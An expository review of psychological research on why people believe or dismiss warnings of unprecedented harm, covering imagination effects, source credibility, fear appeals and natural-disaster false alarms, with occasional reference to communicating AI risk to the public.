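In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the imagined outcome. This made no further difference, so the effect seems to come from picturing the event rather than from finding reasons for it.

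Imagining an event that is hard to picture can make it seem less likely rather than more. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* describes an experiment, first published in 1985, in which Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an illness supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read that it caused headaches, muscle aches and low energy. Others read that it caused an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system, which are much harder to imagine having. Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who also imagined having the easily imagined symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, and those who tried to imagine the harder ones thought they were less likely to.

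Imagining something can also change what people do. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) visited homeowners who had no cable television. About 47% of those who imagined enjoying it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only heard about its benefits. People may not notice that they have changed. In *How Self-Relevant Imagination Affects Memory for Behaviour* (Thomas, Hannula and Loftus, 2006), students imagined replacing caffeinated soft drinks with something else. The number they reported drinking each week fell from 9.0 to 4.9, but they remembered their original answer as 6.2.

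Most of these experiments used small groups of students, and neither Carroll's nor Sherman's result seems to have had a large modern replication. If Sherman's result holds generally, asking people to imagine an AI takeover could backfire. A listener who tries to work out how a computer program would seize power, and gets stuck after the first step, may conclude that it can't happen. His difficulty could mean that the scenario is impossible, or that he knows little about computers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public about AI, makes the related argument that accepting the warning feels like a leap of faith because nobody has lived through anything like an AI takeover.

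A detailed story can help people imagine an extreme event, but it can also lead them to overestimate its probability. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, although this scenario cannot happen without a suspension of relations. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to imagine. Adding convincing steps to a warning may therefore persuade more people while making the scenario less probable.

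### Which memories people use

People have to use things they remember to imagine something new. Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining the Future*, studied this in three surveys of 4,525 Americans during 2020, when COVID was new. They asked how many of 1,000 infected people would die. The median answer was 33 and the mean was 86, while scientists at the time estimated about 7.

The answers varied with experiences that had nothing to do with the virus. People who had been in hospital in the past year for something other than COVID estimated that 11.8% of infected people would die, compared with 7.9% for everyone else. Older people were less worried than younger ones, although they were in far more danger. Respondents over 69 put their own risk of death at 3.6% on average, while those aged 18 to 30 put theirs at 8%. Bordalo and colleagues think that a recent illness helped people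 imagine a COVID death, whereas older people remembered surviving many other kinds of trouble, which made a COVID death harder to imagine.

Surveys can't show that the memories caused the beliefs, so Bordalo and colleagues ran an experiment in 2023 with 3,000 people. They first asked some participants to recall a case of identity theft, money trouble or the death of a loved one. All participants then estimated their chance of suffering from a severe cyberattack on the country within five years. Among people who had lived through the experience in question, recalling identity theft raised the estimates by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Recalling money trouble raised them by 0.12, and recalling a death by 0.10, which could be due to chance. Participants had rated identity theft as most similar to a cyberattack and a death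 as least similar. The study was large and preregistered, so it is better evidence than the experiments of the 1970s and 1980s. The effects it found are real but small.

Two people can hear the same warning about AI and disagree because one remembers a chatbot making a silly mistake and the other remembers losing a job to automation. Such memories may have little bearing on extreme harms, just as a stolen credit card is hardly evidence about an attack on the power grid.

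Imagination seems to help most when people combine it with facts. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* reports that Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues found that people judged pandemic risks better after pairing facts with imagined consequences. In a related study, imagining a personalised scenario raised the perceived risk of transmission only in older adults, who were in greater danger. For an unprecedented harm, though, people have no reliable figure to combine with what they imagine.

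### Risks that people read about and risks they live with

For decades psychologists thought that people give small probabilities too much weight, as they seem to when they buy lottery tickets. In nearly all the experiments behind this view, researchers told people the probabilities. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), compared 50 students who read the probabilities with 50 who had to discover them by clicking two buttons and seeing what came up. The second group could click as often as they liked before choosing for real money.

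One of the problems resembled a decision about insurance. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, so the certain loss was slightly better on average. Of those who read the probabilities, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking. Across six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Each percentage is based on 25 students, so the individual figures are rough.

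Much of the difference arose because students stopped clicking early. They typically tried each button about seven times, and someone who takes seven draws has a 48% chance of never seeing an event that comes up one time in ten. According to *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013), Fox and Hadar thought that these missed events explained the result and that students did not underweight what they had seen. Barron and Ursino argue that missed events are only part of the explanation. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but a gap remained when the samples were almost perfectly representative. The size of the gap also depended on the kind of choice people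 faced.

Limited experience alone would be enough to make people underestimate very rare harms. If a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, someone who lives with it for 50 years has a 95% chance of never seeing one. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that a similar process leads doctors and parents to see vaccine risks differently. Both may know that a vaccine causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000, but few doctors have seen such a case, so the figure may worry parents more. The doctors' experience doesn't mislead them here, since the vaccine is worth having.

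Someone who hears a warning about a familiar technology has both a description of the danger and their own safe experience. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, found that a warning changed people's choices less if they had already taken the risk safely for a while than if the warning came at the start. If this holds outside the laboratory, the engineers and officials who have worked with a technology longest will be the hardest to alarm. They may also know the most about it, so their calm could reflect either habit or knowledge.

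### Accelerating growth

Warnings about new technology often describe something that grows faster and faster, and people are bad at predicting such growth. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) showed students an index of pollution that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked for its value five years later. If the pattern continues, the answer is about 22,000. In their experiments, it was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give an answer less than a tenth of the correct one. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

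The errors were regular enough for a formula to describe them. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, people continue an exponential series with a constant growth factor that is much too small. They typically behave as if the exponent were less than a fifth of its true size. A student who starts from 148 and uses exactly a fifth of the true exponent would predict an index of about 400. The paper also reports that showing people more of the series does not improve their answers.

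Presenting exponential growth as a falling series helps people judge it somewhat better. Population growth, for example, can be shown as a rising number of people per hectare or as a falling area per person. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people underestimated the change much less when the series fell, though only about a quarter of them met the statistical norm in the numerical version of the task.

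Researchers have found the bias repeatedly since then, including in judgments of debt and savings. In the spring of 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans tended to see the spread of the coronavirus as roughly linear, and that correcting this mistake increased their support for social distancing. Misunderstanding growth can therefore affect whether people accept a precaution, even when they already believe the danger is real.

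Trippenbach and colleagues think the same bias makes stories about self-improving AI feel unrealistic and therefore easy to dismiss. This is plausible, but in the laboratory a formula determines the right answer, whereas nobody knows how long a real trend will last. Epidemics, for example, always level off. Someone who expects AI progress to slow may be failing to extend the curve, or may have a good reason to think that money or electricity will run short. If a forecaster has extended a trend too far, the bias may even bring the listener's estimate closer to the truth.

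### How bad extinction would be

People also struggle to judge how large a loss would be. The psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people's feelings do not increase in proportion to the number of victims, an effect he calls psychic numbing. In a 1997 study, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When the disease killed 15,000 people a year, the median answer was 9,000. When it killed 290,000, the median answer was 100,000. Participants apparently valued each life less when more people were dying.

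There is little evidence for a better-known version of the idea, that one victim's story makes people far more willing to help than statistics do. In 2007, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported that people gave an average of $2.38 to help a named, starving girl and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with about 1,000 participants and found no such effect. An earlier meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help.

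In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people about extinction using a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because extinction would also prevent all future generations. Schubert and colleagues replaced the first war with a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity. Most participants thought extinction was bad and worth preventing, but only about 23% of the Americans agreed with Parfit about which difference was greater.

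Participants' answers changed a great deal with the wording. About half agreed with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad when told to consider the long-term consequences, and about 77% did when also told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and very good future. Nearly half agreed when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, so the thought of so many deaths may ordinarily distract people from the lost future.

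The majority's first answer isn't obviously a mistake. Someone who counts only deaths should think the first difference greater, because it is the death of 80% of the population, while the second is the death of the other 20%. These participants may have understood the numbers, and their answers don't show how probable they thought extinction was. A person may also accept a warning completely but see less reason than the speaker to treat extinction as different from other disasters.

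### Reminders of death

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people are likely to dismiss warnings of extinction, such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", because they defend themselves against reminders of death. They base this on terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people suppress their fear of death by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's values.

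In a typical experiment, American students write about their own death or a neutral topic such as watching television, then read one essay that praises the United States and one that criticises it. Greenberg and colleagues (1994) found that students who had written about death preferred the patriotic essay more strongly. Burke, Martens and Faucher (2010) combined 277 such experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35, which is large for social psychology.

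In 2022, Klein and colleagues published a more careful test of the effect, called Many Labs 4, in which 21 laboratories repeated the 1994 experiment with 2,220 participants. The effect did not appear under any of the conditions, even in laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers. Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski objected that the analysis included laboratories with fewer participants than the plan required, and said that the effect appeared in part of the data when they kept to the plan. Haaf and colleagues then analysed the data under many rules for whom to include, and most of the results favoured no effect. The earlier figure may be inflated because researchers mostly published their successes, which can make an average of published studies far too high.

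Even if the theory is right, liking a patriotic essay after thinking about death is very different from disbelieving an argument about AI. Frightened listeners might equally support stricter laws to protect their way of life. People may well turn away from talk of extinction, but these experiments don't show that they do, and tests of actual AI messages are better evidence.

### Fiction and film

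Other writers worry, conversely, that films make AI extinction too easy to believe. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, use the example of Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. They distinguish worry that grows because of new evidence from worry that grows for other reasons, such as watching a well-acted film. They also use the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry" to argue that fear of Skynet leaves people less concerned about duller dangers such as climate change.

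The availability experiments support the first part of this argument, since imagining something can make it seem more likely. But Agar and Vilaça decline to estimate how probable a hostile superintelligence is, and without an estimate nobody can say whether people worry about it too much. Evensen and colleagues (2021) also found evidence against the finite pool. They questioned the same British residents before and during the pandemic and found that their concern about climate change had hardly fallen.

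A famous film can also make a warning harder to believe. An unreliable source can easily repeat a well-known story, so a rational listener should give less weight to a warning that sounds like *The Terminator*, unless the speaker has evidence a screenwriter would lack.

Lowe and colleagues (2006) studied British viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which climate change brings on a sudden ice age. They found that the film made viewers more anxious about climate change and other environmental risks, but weakened their belief that climate change would cause extreme events. Viewers had trouble telling the science from the fiction, and may have discounted both.

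The best-known case is *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, which about 100 million Americans watched in November 1983. Schofield and Pavelchak, and separately Feldman and Sigelman, studied its effects on viewers. On the whole, the research suggests that the film made people think and worry more about nuclear war, but had much less effect on how likely they thought it was or what policies they wanted. Trippenbach and colleagues think the film succeeded in mobilising the public because people remembered Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. Viewers of a film about AI have no comparable memories.

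President Reagan saw the film a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In the same entry, he concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. Many of the film's admirers wanted fewer missiles and could have shared his views except on the need for a deterrent.

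## Experiments on alarming messages and their sources

People usually hear about an extreme danger from someone else, so they judge the speaker along with the danger. In some experiments, people trusted a speaker less after he said something improbable. In others, mentioning a danger made a speaker seem more competent, and people believed claims about hazards more readily than claims about benefits. Someone who warns of an unprecedented harm is saying something both improbable and threatening, so it isn't obvious which result applies.

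### How an improbable claim affects trust

Bovens and Hartmann's model implies that a speaker loses trust by saying something unexpected. Collins and colleagues tested this with invented speakers who made everyday claims on topics such as horse racing, the weather in Stockholm and cough remedies. One speaker, Michael, was described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. He told some participants that plenty to drink was one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and told others that valium was.

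Some participants rated from 0 to 10 how convincing the claim was, before and after they learned who had made it. Others rated the speaker's reliability before and after they heard the claim. Collins and colleagues ran both versions with volunteers recruited mostly through Lund University in Sweden, and then with workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The effect size in the table is roughly the average change divided by how much the change varied between participants.

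| Participants | What they rated | What they learned | Average change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99, Lund | The claim | Source is reliable | +1.84 | 1.31 |
| | | Source is unreliable | −0.72 | −0.49 |
| 131, Lund | The source | Claim is expected | +0.45 | 0.49 |
| | | Claim is unexpected | −1.12 | −0.82 |
| 79, Mechanical Turk | The claim | Source is reliable | +2.23 | 1.58 |
| | | Source is unreliable | −1.73 | −1.08 |
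| 79, Mechanical Turk | The source | Claim is expected | +0.51 | 0.56 |
| | | Claim is unexpected | −0.20 | −0.18 |

The Lund volunteers clearly trusted a source less after it made an unexpected claim. The Mechanical Turk result was inconclusive, since the true effect could have been zero or moderately negative. The results may differ because the Mechanical Turk workers found the unexpected claims less surprising. Before they knew who was speaking, they rated those claims 4.31 out of 10 for convincingness on average, compared with 2.96 at Lund. Both groups found the claims doubtful but not absurd, so the experiments don't show how much trust a speaker loses by predicting something most listeners consider nearly impossible.

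Participants believed a claim less after learning that it came from an unreliable source. Collins and colleagues take this as evidence for Olsson and Angere's model, in which a claim from an unreliable enough source counts as evidence for the opposite. A simpler explanation is that participants first saw the claim by itself and may have assumed that an ordinary, sensible person had made it. When they learned that the speaker was a drug addict, they could have lost the confidence that this assumption gave them, without treating the addict's word as evidence against the claim.

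In a final experiment with 416 people, Collins and colleagues had some participants read that Michael had made an expected or an unexpected claim to someone else, and had then told the participants that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks and strokes. Participants rated only the claim about the medicine and were not asked about reliability. Ratings were 0.64 points lower after an unexpected claim than after an expected one, an effect size of 0.38. Compared with a third group that read only the claim about the medicine, ratings were 0.56 points lower after an unexpected claim and 0.09 points higher after an expected one. The comparisons with the third group suggest that one strange statement lowers a speaker's credibility more than one sensible statement raises it, but Collins and colleagues consider them too uncertain to support a conclusion.

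A good argument may not make up for a bad source. Collins and colleagues describe earlier work by Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), who asked people about a made-up sports drink. A message about the drink gave either facts and figures or anonymous opinions, and came from either a consumer watchdog or a promotional email. Good arguments from a reliable source were more convincing than the sum of the separate effects of argument and source. Bayes' rule implies the same pattern, because someone who doubts the messenger should also doubt the figures.

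News readers seem to pay less attention to the source. In *Source v. Content Effects on Judgments of News Believability*, Austin and Dong (1994) gave 516 people one of three types of message from a source with one of three reputations. People found the more innocuous messages more believable. The source's reputation had no direct effect, and its effect didn't depend on the type of message. If, as Sorensen suggests, a source's credibility stops counting when people don't expect a disaster, reputation should have helped the innocuous stories more than the alarming ones. However, alarming stories are often also unlikely, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers doubted them because they were alarming or because they were unlikely.

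Age may also matter. Watkins reports in *Generation gap persists when judging news credibility* that Austin's team found in 1994 that younger people relied more on a story's content and older people more on its source.

How people judge a message also depends on how soon the issue will affect them. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) told students that their university might introduce a compulsory final examination. Students who were told it would start the next year were influenced most by the quality of the arguments, while those told it would start in ten years were influenced more by whether an expert had proposed it. A warning about a harm with no date is closer to the second case, so listeners may depend heavily on who gives it.

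### Why mentioning danger can help

Boyer and Parren (2015), in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, found that warning of a danger can make a source seem more competent. They asked 111 Americans to compare pairs of texts about a trek in the Amazon, a computer program and a recipe for wildebeest stew. The texts in each pair differed in only one sentence. For example, one description of the trek mentioned leeches that cause deep burns, while the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers. Asked which writer was more competent, 73% chose the one who mentioned leeches and 22% chose the other. The writer who warned of a danger was also chosen more often for the program, by 69% to 26%, and for the stew, by 56% to 41%, though the stew result is weak because it is close to an even split.

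Boyer and Parren ran a second study to check whether people simply respect criticism. This time the other writer said something negative but not dangerous, such as that the region has few roads. Between 60% and 73% of the 129 participants still preferred the writer who mentioned a danger. A third study, with 128 people, used a seaside resort, babies' nappies and a washing machine. Other people had rated the dangers beforehand, and they found only the washing machine warning, that a fast spin could damage delicate fabrics, clearly more dangerous than the merely negative sentence. It was also the only warning that made its writer seem more competent.

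In the fourth study, 69 people read the texts one at a time and rated their usefulness from 1 to 7. The first text they read scored 5.4 if it contained a warning and 5.5 if it was neutral. The warning raised ratings only when readers had already seen a text without one. In the fifth study, 68 people tended to judge the writers who mentioned dangers more competent but less pleasant, with no clear overall difference in honesty.

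These judgments could be reasonable, because a writer who knows which keys will crash an installation has probably installed the program, whereas anyone can say that the Amazon has birds. Participants may have been responding to signs of experience rather than to the threat itself, and nobody can show that kind of experience with a harm that has never happened.

Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, studied belief in the claims themselves. They worded each of ten facts as a hazard and as a benefit. Benjamin Hilbig had already used this method in Germany, comparing, for example, "5% of heart attacks are lethal" with the equivalent statement that 95% are not. Since both versions are true or false together, knowledge of the subject gives no reason to believe one more than the other. In the first American study, 202 volunteers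 rated the truth of the hazard versions at 4.74 out of 7 on average, and the benefit versions at 4.34. In the second, 977 volunteers gave them 4.59 and 4.16. Both differences are about half a standard deviation. Fessler and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people more readily believed that a product was dangerous than that it was safe.

They compare people to smoke detectors, which should err towards false alarms because missing a fire is far worse than going off over burnt toast. They argue that natural selection made people credulous about hazards for the same reason. Strictly, this is a reason to act on a warning rather than to believe it. Asking people to rate how true a statement is may not separate the two, because someone who would rather be safe may call the statement true.

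Some people show the bias more than others. In *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not*, Samore, Fessler and colleagues (2018) asked two samples of about 440 Americans to judge statements about hazards and benefits, such as that kale contains a toxic metal or that carrots greatly improve vision. Hazards again scored higher, on a measure that combined belief in the statement with the perceived size of the hazard or benefit. The gap was wider among conservatives, even after their party had won the 2016 elections, which counts against the idea that people see more dangers when their side is out of power. Political views and demographic details together explained only about 4% of the differences between people, so a listener's party would tell a speaker very little about how that listener would respond.

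The same bias may also make warnings weaker evidence. Fessler and colleagues collected 220 popular urban legends, all untrue, and asked seven students to judge whether each described a hazard or a benefit. The students found a hazard in 78% of their judgments and a benefit in 24%. As more such stories circulate, listeners have more reason to discount the next alarming one, even if it is true.

### Separating threat from improbability

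The two sets of findings are compatible. Claims about leeches and toxic kale are threatening but easy to believe, while a claim about valium for a cough is improbable and not very threatening. Boyer and Parren deliberately avoided outlandish dangers because they expected many participants to reject them without considering them. In warnings of unprecedented harm, threat and improbability usually increase together, so a manager who balked at a warning of a 15.7-metre tsunami could have been responding to either.

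An experiment could separate them by varying each one independently. Suppose an engineer tells people one of these things about a new home battery:

| | Not dangerous | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Probable** | It holds less charge in cold weather. | It can catch fire if someone punctures it. |
| **Improbable** | It charges faster near a houseplant. | It gives off a gas that can kill a sleeping family. |

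A separate group would first rate the claims without knowing the source, and the experimenter would adjust the wording until the two claims in each row seemed equally probable. Participants would then rate both the claim and the engineer, before and after hearing the claim from him. Asking them separately how likely the danger is and whether they would keep the battery would help distinguish belief from caution. If mentioning danger makes any speaker seem more competent, the engineer should seem more competent with the right-hand claim in both rows. If it helps only when the claim is believable, mentioning the fire should raise his rating but mentioning the gas should not. He might even seem less competent with the gas claim than with the houseplant claim, since listeners may associate improbable disasters with cranks.

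None of the researchers above ran this experiment, and if anyone else has, the result is not well known. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) tested part of the question by showing people a clear picture of how common an outcome was. People still judged the outcome more likely when it was extremely bad than when it was fairly neutral. Someone could do something about the outcome, which fits the smoke-detector explanation. But participants could see the probability for themselves, so there was no speaker to trust or distrust.

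### Speaking against one's own interest

A speaker with a poor reputation can become persuasive by arguing against his own interests. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had people read an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued that prosecutors should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more.

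Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) studied why this happens, using a political speech that favoured the environment over business. The speaker's background or audience gave some students reason to expect him to take the other side. These students thought him less biased than other students did and moved further towards his view. Eagly and colleagues distinguished two suspicions that a speaker can overcome by taking an unexpected position. Listeners may think that his background has given him a one-sided picture of the facts (knowledge bias), or that he knows the facts but won't state them honestly (reporting bias).

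This fits Bovens and Hartmann's model if unreliable speakers seldom make claims against their own interests. The effect depends on the listener being right about what the speaker stands to gain. A chemist who says that his company's best-selling solvent causes cancer seems to be speaking against his interest, until the listener learns that the company has just patented a replacement. A warning may also cost the speaker money but bring him attention, research funds or influence over new rules, and listeners can disagree about which matters more to him. Even a real sacrifice shows only that he is sincere, since he may have misread his data.

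### Fear appeals and dire messages

Fear appeals are messages that try to persuade people by describing what will happen to them if they ignore the advice. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people, in a meta-analysis and found that fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. They found no circumstances in which the messages backfired, though health campaigners have long worried that frightening people makes them stop listening. The messages worked better when they told people they could do something about the danger, and when they recommended a one-time action rather than a repeated one.

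In a stricter analysis of a small number of experiments, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) found that a threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond to it. This condition may matter more than the average effect for warnings about new technology, which often give ordinary listeners nothing to do. Most fear-appeal studies also concern dangers such as smoking and disease, which the audience already accepts as real. They test whether fear moves people to act, and provide little evidence about whether it makes a doubtful claim more believable.

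The best-known evidence that dire messages reduce belief comes from Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They proposed that news of a catastrophe threatens people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that some people protect this belief by denying the catastrophe. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, 97 Berkeley students in the first experiment read an article about global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the apocalyptic ending increased scepticism about global warming and the hopeful ending reduced it.

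The second experiment had only 45 participants, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. Half of them unscrambled sentences saying, for example, that justice will always prevail, and the rest unscrambled sentences saying that it often will not. After watching alarming videos about global warming, those who had read that justice prevails were more sceptical.

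With so few people, either result could easily be a fluke. Feinberg and Willer came to agree. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) called the original studies underpowered (too small to detect the effect reliably) and proposed replications with 6,860 people. Even if the effect is real, it applied to people who strongly believed in a just world, and the hopeful article described the same problem as the dire one. It would therefore support adding a solution to a warning, but not playing down the danger.

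Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test of climate messages, with more than 59,000 participants in 63 countries, according to Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). They compared 11 messages and exercises, one of which presented the dire consequences of climate change to provoke negative emotions. This message raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other approach. The largest gain in belief, only about 2%, came from an exercise that made climate change feel closer and more personal.

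Participants could also do a tedious task to have trees planted. None of the 11 approaches persuaded people to do more of it, and several led them to do less. Members of the team, writing for Resilience, conclude that people who feel doomed may post about the catastrophe instead of doing anything about it. But posting takes a few seconds and the tree task took effort, so effort rather than despair may explain the difference. The experiment gives little support to the fear that dire messages destroy belief, but it shows that an alarming message can spread widely without changing what people do.

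### Limits of short online studies

Asking people for their views before they read a message can change the views they report afterwards. Chinn and Hart (2021, *Effects of consensus messages and political ideology on climate change attitudes*) tested messages about how many scientists agree on climate change. They concluded that the messages' overall effects on sceptics' attitudes were probably an artifact of the study design, because the effects appeared only when participants had stated their views beforehand. People who have already given a rating may feel that the researcher expects a different one the second time. In most of Collins and colleagues' experiments, participants gave ratings before and after, which is a reason to put more weight on the final experiment, where they gave only one.

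Participants may also not read carefully. Boyer and Parren recruited 719 people for their five studies and excluded about 30% for finishing too quickly. Fessler and colleagues recruited volunteers through online advertisements for a study called "Truth or Trash?", which probably attracted people with an interest in dubious news. Better samples can fix this recruitment problem. Sinclair (2025), in *Reply to Loh and Ren*, reports that some climate interventions worked again, and did not backfire, in nationally representative samples that included people who deny climate change. These interventions were not specifically dire messages.

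Even with larger and better samples, participants would still be judging a stranger described in one line of text. Outside the laboratory, people may hear a scientist repeat a warning for ten years, watch other scientists dispute it and notice whether her smaller predictions come true. A five-minute study can't show whether trust recovers after an improbable claim, or whether fear lasts until people can act on it. Believing a false warning also has no consequences for participants. A government that believes one may close an industry, so its officials have reason to be harder to convince than study participants.

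Researchers also have trouble testing extreme warnings realistically. Participants can guess that a catastrophe they read about is invented, and their disbelief is then weak evidence of how they would treat a serious warning. To avoid this, an experimenter would have to convince people that an unprecedented disaster might really be coming, and few ethics committees would allow that.

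## Field studies of warnings and false alarms in natural disasters

Soon after a tornado or flood threatens a town, researchers can ask residents what they did about a real danger. These field studies are the best evidence on how warnings affect action, though nearly all concern hazards the residents already knew about.

### How people check a warning

In May 2011 a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri. The National Weather Service interviewed nearly 100 people there and found that most had not taken shelter at the first siren. They waited for another sign of danger, such as a second siren, an urgent television broadcast or the sight of the storm.

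Disaster researchers use the term "milling" for the stage when people who have received a warning look for confirmation. In their 1990 review, Mileti and Sorensen treated this as a normal part of responding. In a widely used model by Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry, people consider what they can see of the hazard, what others are doing and the official message, and look for more information if they are still unsure.

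Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of 12 southeastern American states. People who had taken no action during a past tornado could choose several reasons. The most common, chosen by 1,341 people, was that they had not believed the storm was a threat. Past experience had led 868 to think they were not in danger, and 443 said that no one else was taking action. Only 459 had doubted that the alert was accurate, so most seem to have questioned the danger to themselves more than the forecast.

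Checking with neighbours is sensible if they know something, but their calm is no evidence of safety if they are also waiting to see what everyone else does. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two of the experimenters' assistants, who ignored it.

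### Normalcy bias and the 80% figure

Many writers blame slow responses on normalcy bias, a tendency to interpret signs of danger as part of ordinary life. They often add that about 80% of people show it in a disaster. The Survival Mom's *Normalcy Bias*, for example, credits this figure to "researchers". An article quoted in the MetaFilter post *Remember, it's not cool to overreact* (2022) claims instead that 70% of people will wait until it is too late.

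The usual citation for the 80% figure is a 2013 article by Esther Inglis-Arkell on the website io9. The academic sources listed for it include a 1994 paper by Haim Omer and Nahman Alon on treating disaster trauma and a 1993 study of deaths in a Bangladeshi cyclone. Neither appears to be a survey of how people in general respond to warnings.

An older estimate may be the real origin. In 1951 the Canadian psychiatrist James Tyhurst wrote that about three quarters of people were stunned and bewildered when a disaster struck, while smaller groups stayed calm or behaved in ways that made things worse. The psychologist John Leach later gave similar proportions, and popular books on survival turned them into a "10-80-10" rule. But Tyhurst was describing people in the middle of a disaster. Someone too dazed to move may still recognize that a fire is an emergency, and his reaction is weak evidence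 of how he would have treated a warning the day before.

Responses also vary too much between disasters for the 80% figure to hold as a general rule. By most estimates, at least four fifths of New Orleans's residents left before Hurricane Katrina, which writers often use as an example of normalcy bias. Many of those who stayed had no car or nowhere to go.

The word "bias" also implies that people judged badly. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, so people who ignore one will usually come to no harm. To show bias, a researcher would have to show that they thought the danger less likely than their evidence suggested, which can't be determined from a death toll.

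A narrower version of the idea has better support. The geographer Robert Kates found in the early 1960s that people living on American flood plains tended to treat the largest flood they remembered as the largest worth worrying about. *Normalcy bias*, an EA Forum entry from Forrest Landry's list of biases about extinction risks, similarly argues that once engineers have eliminated the regular small floods, people build on the flood plain and are unprepared for a large one. What happened at TEPCO was closer to this than to a refusal to believe in tsunamis.

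### False alarms in the laboratory

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to respond less to warnings after false alarms. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in experiments described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told participants to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. But participants could only wait for the shock, so the experiments didn't measure their willingness to take precautions.

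In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide, over a series of trials, whether to salt a town's roads. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight temperature and a computer's advice on whether to salt. In the usual version of this game, salting costs $1,000 and a freeze on untreated roads costs $6,000. Salting therefore lowers expected costs whenever the chance of freezing is above 1 in 6, so even good advice can produce mostly false alarms.

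The study had 354 participants and found a moderate cry-wolf effect. Lim and colleagues note, however, that lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly improve compliance. Telling people the probability of freezing did make them more likely to trust and follow the warnings, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). Someone told that there is a 20% chance of freezing has less reason to feel deceived by a mild night than someone told only to salt the roads.

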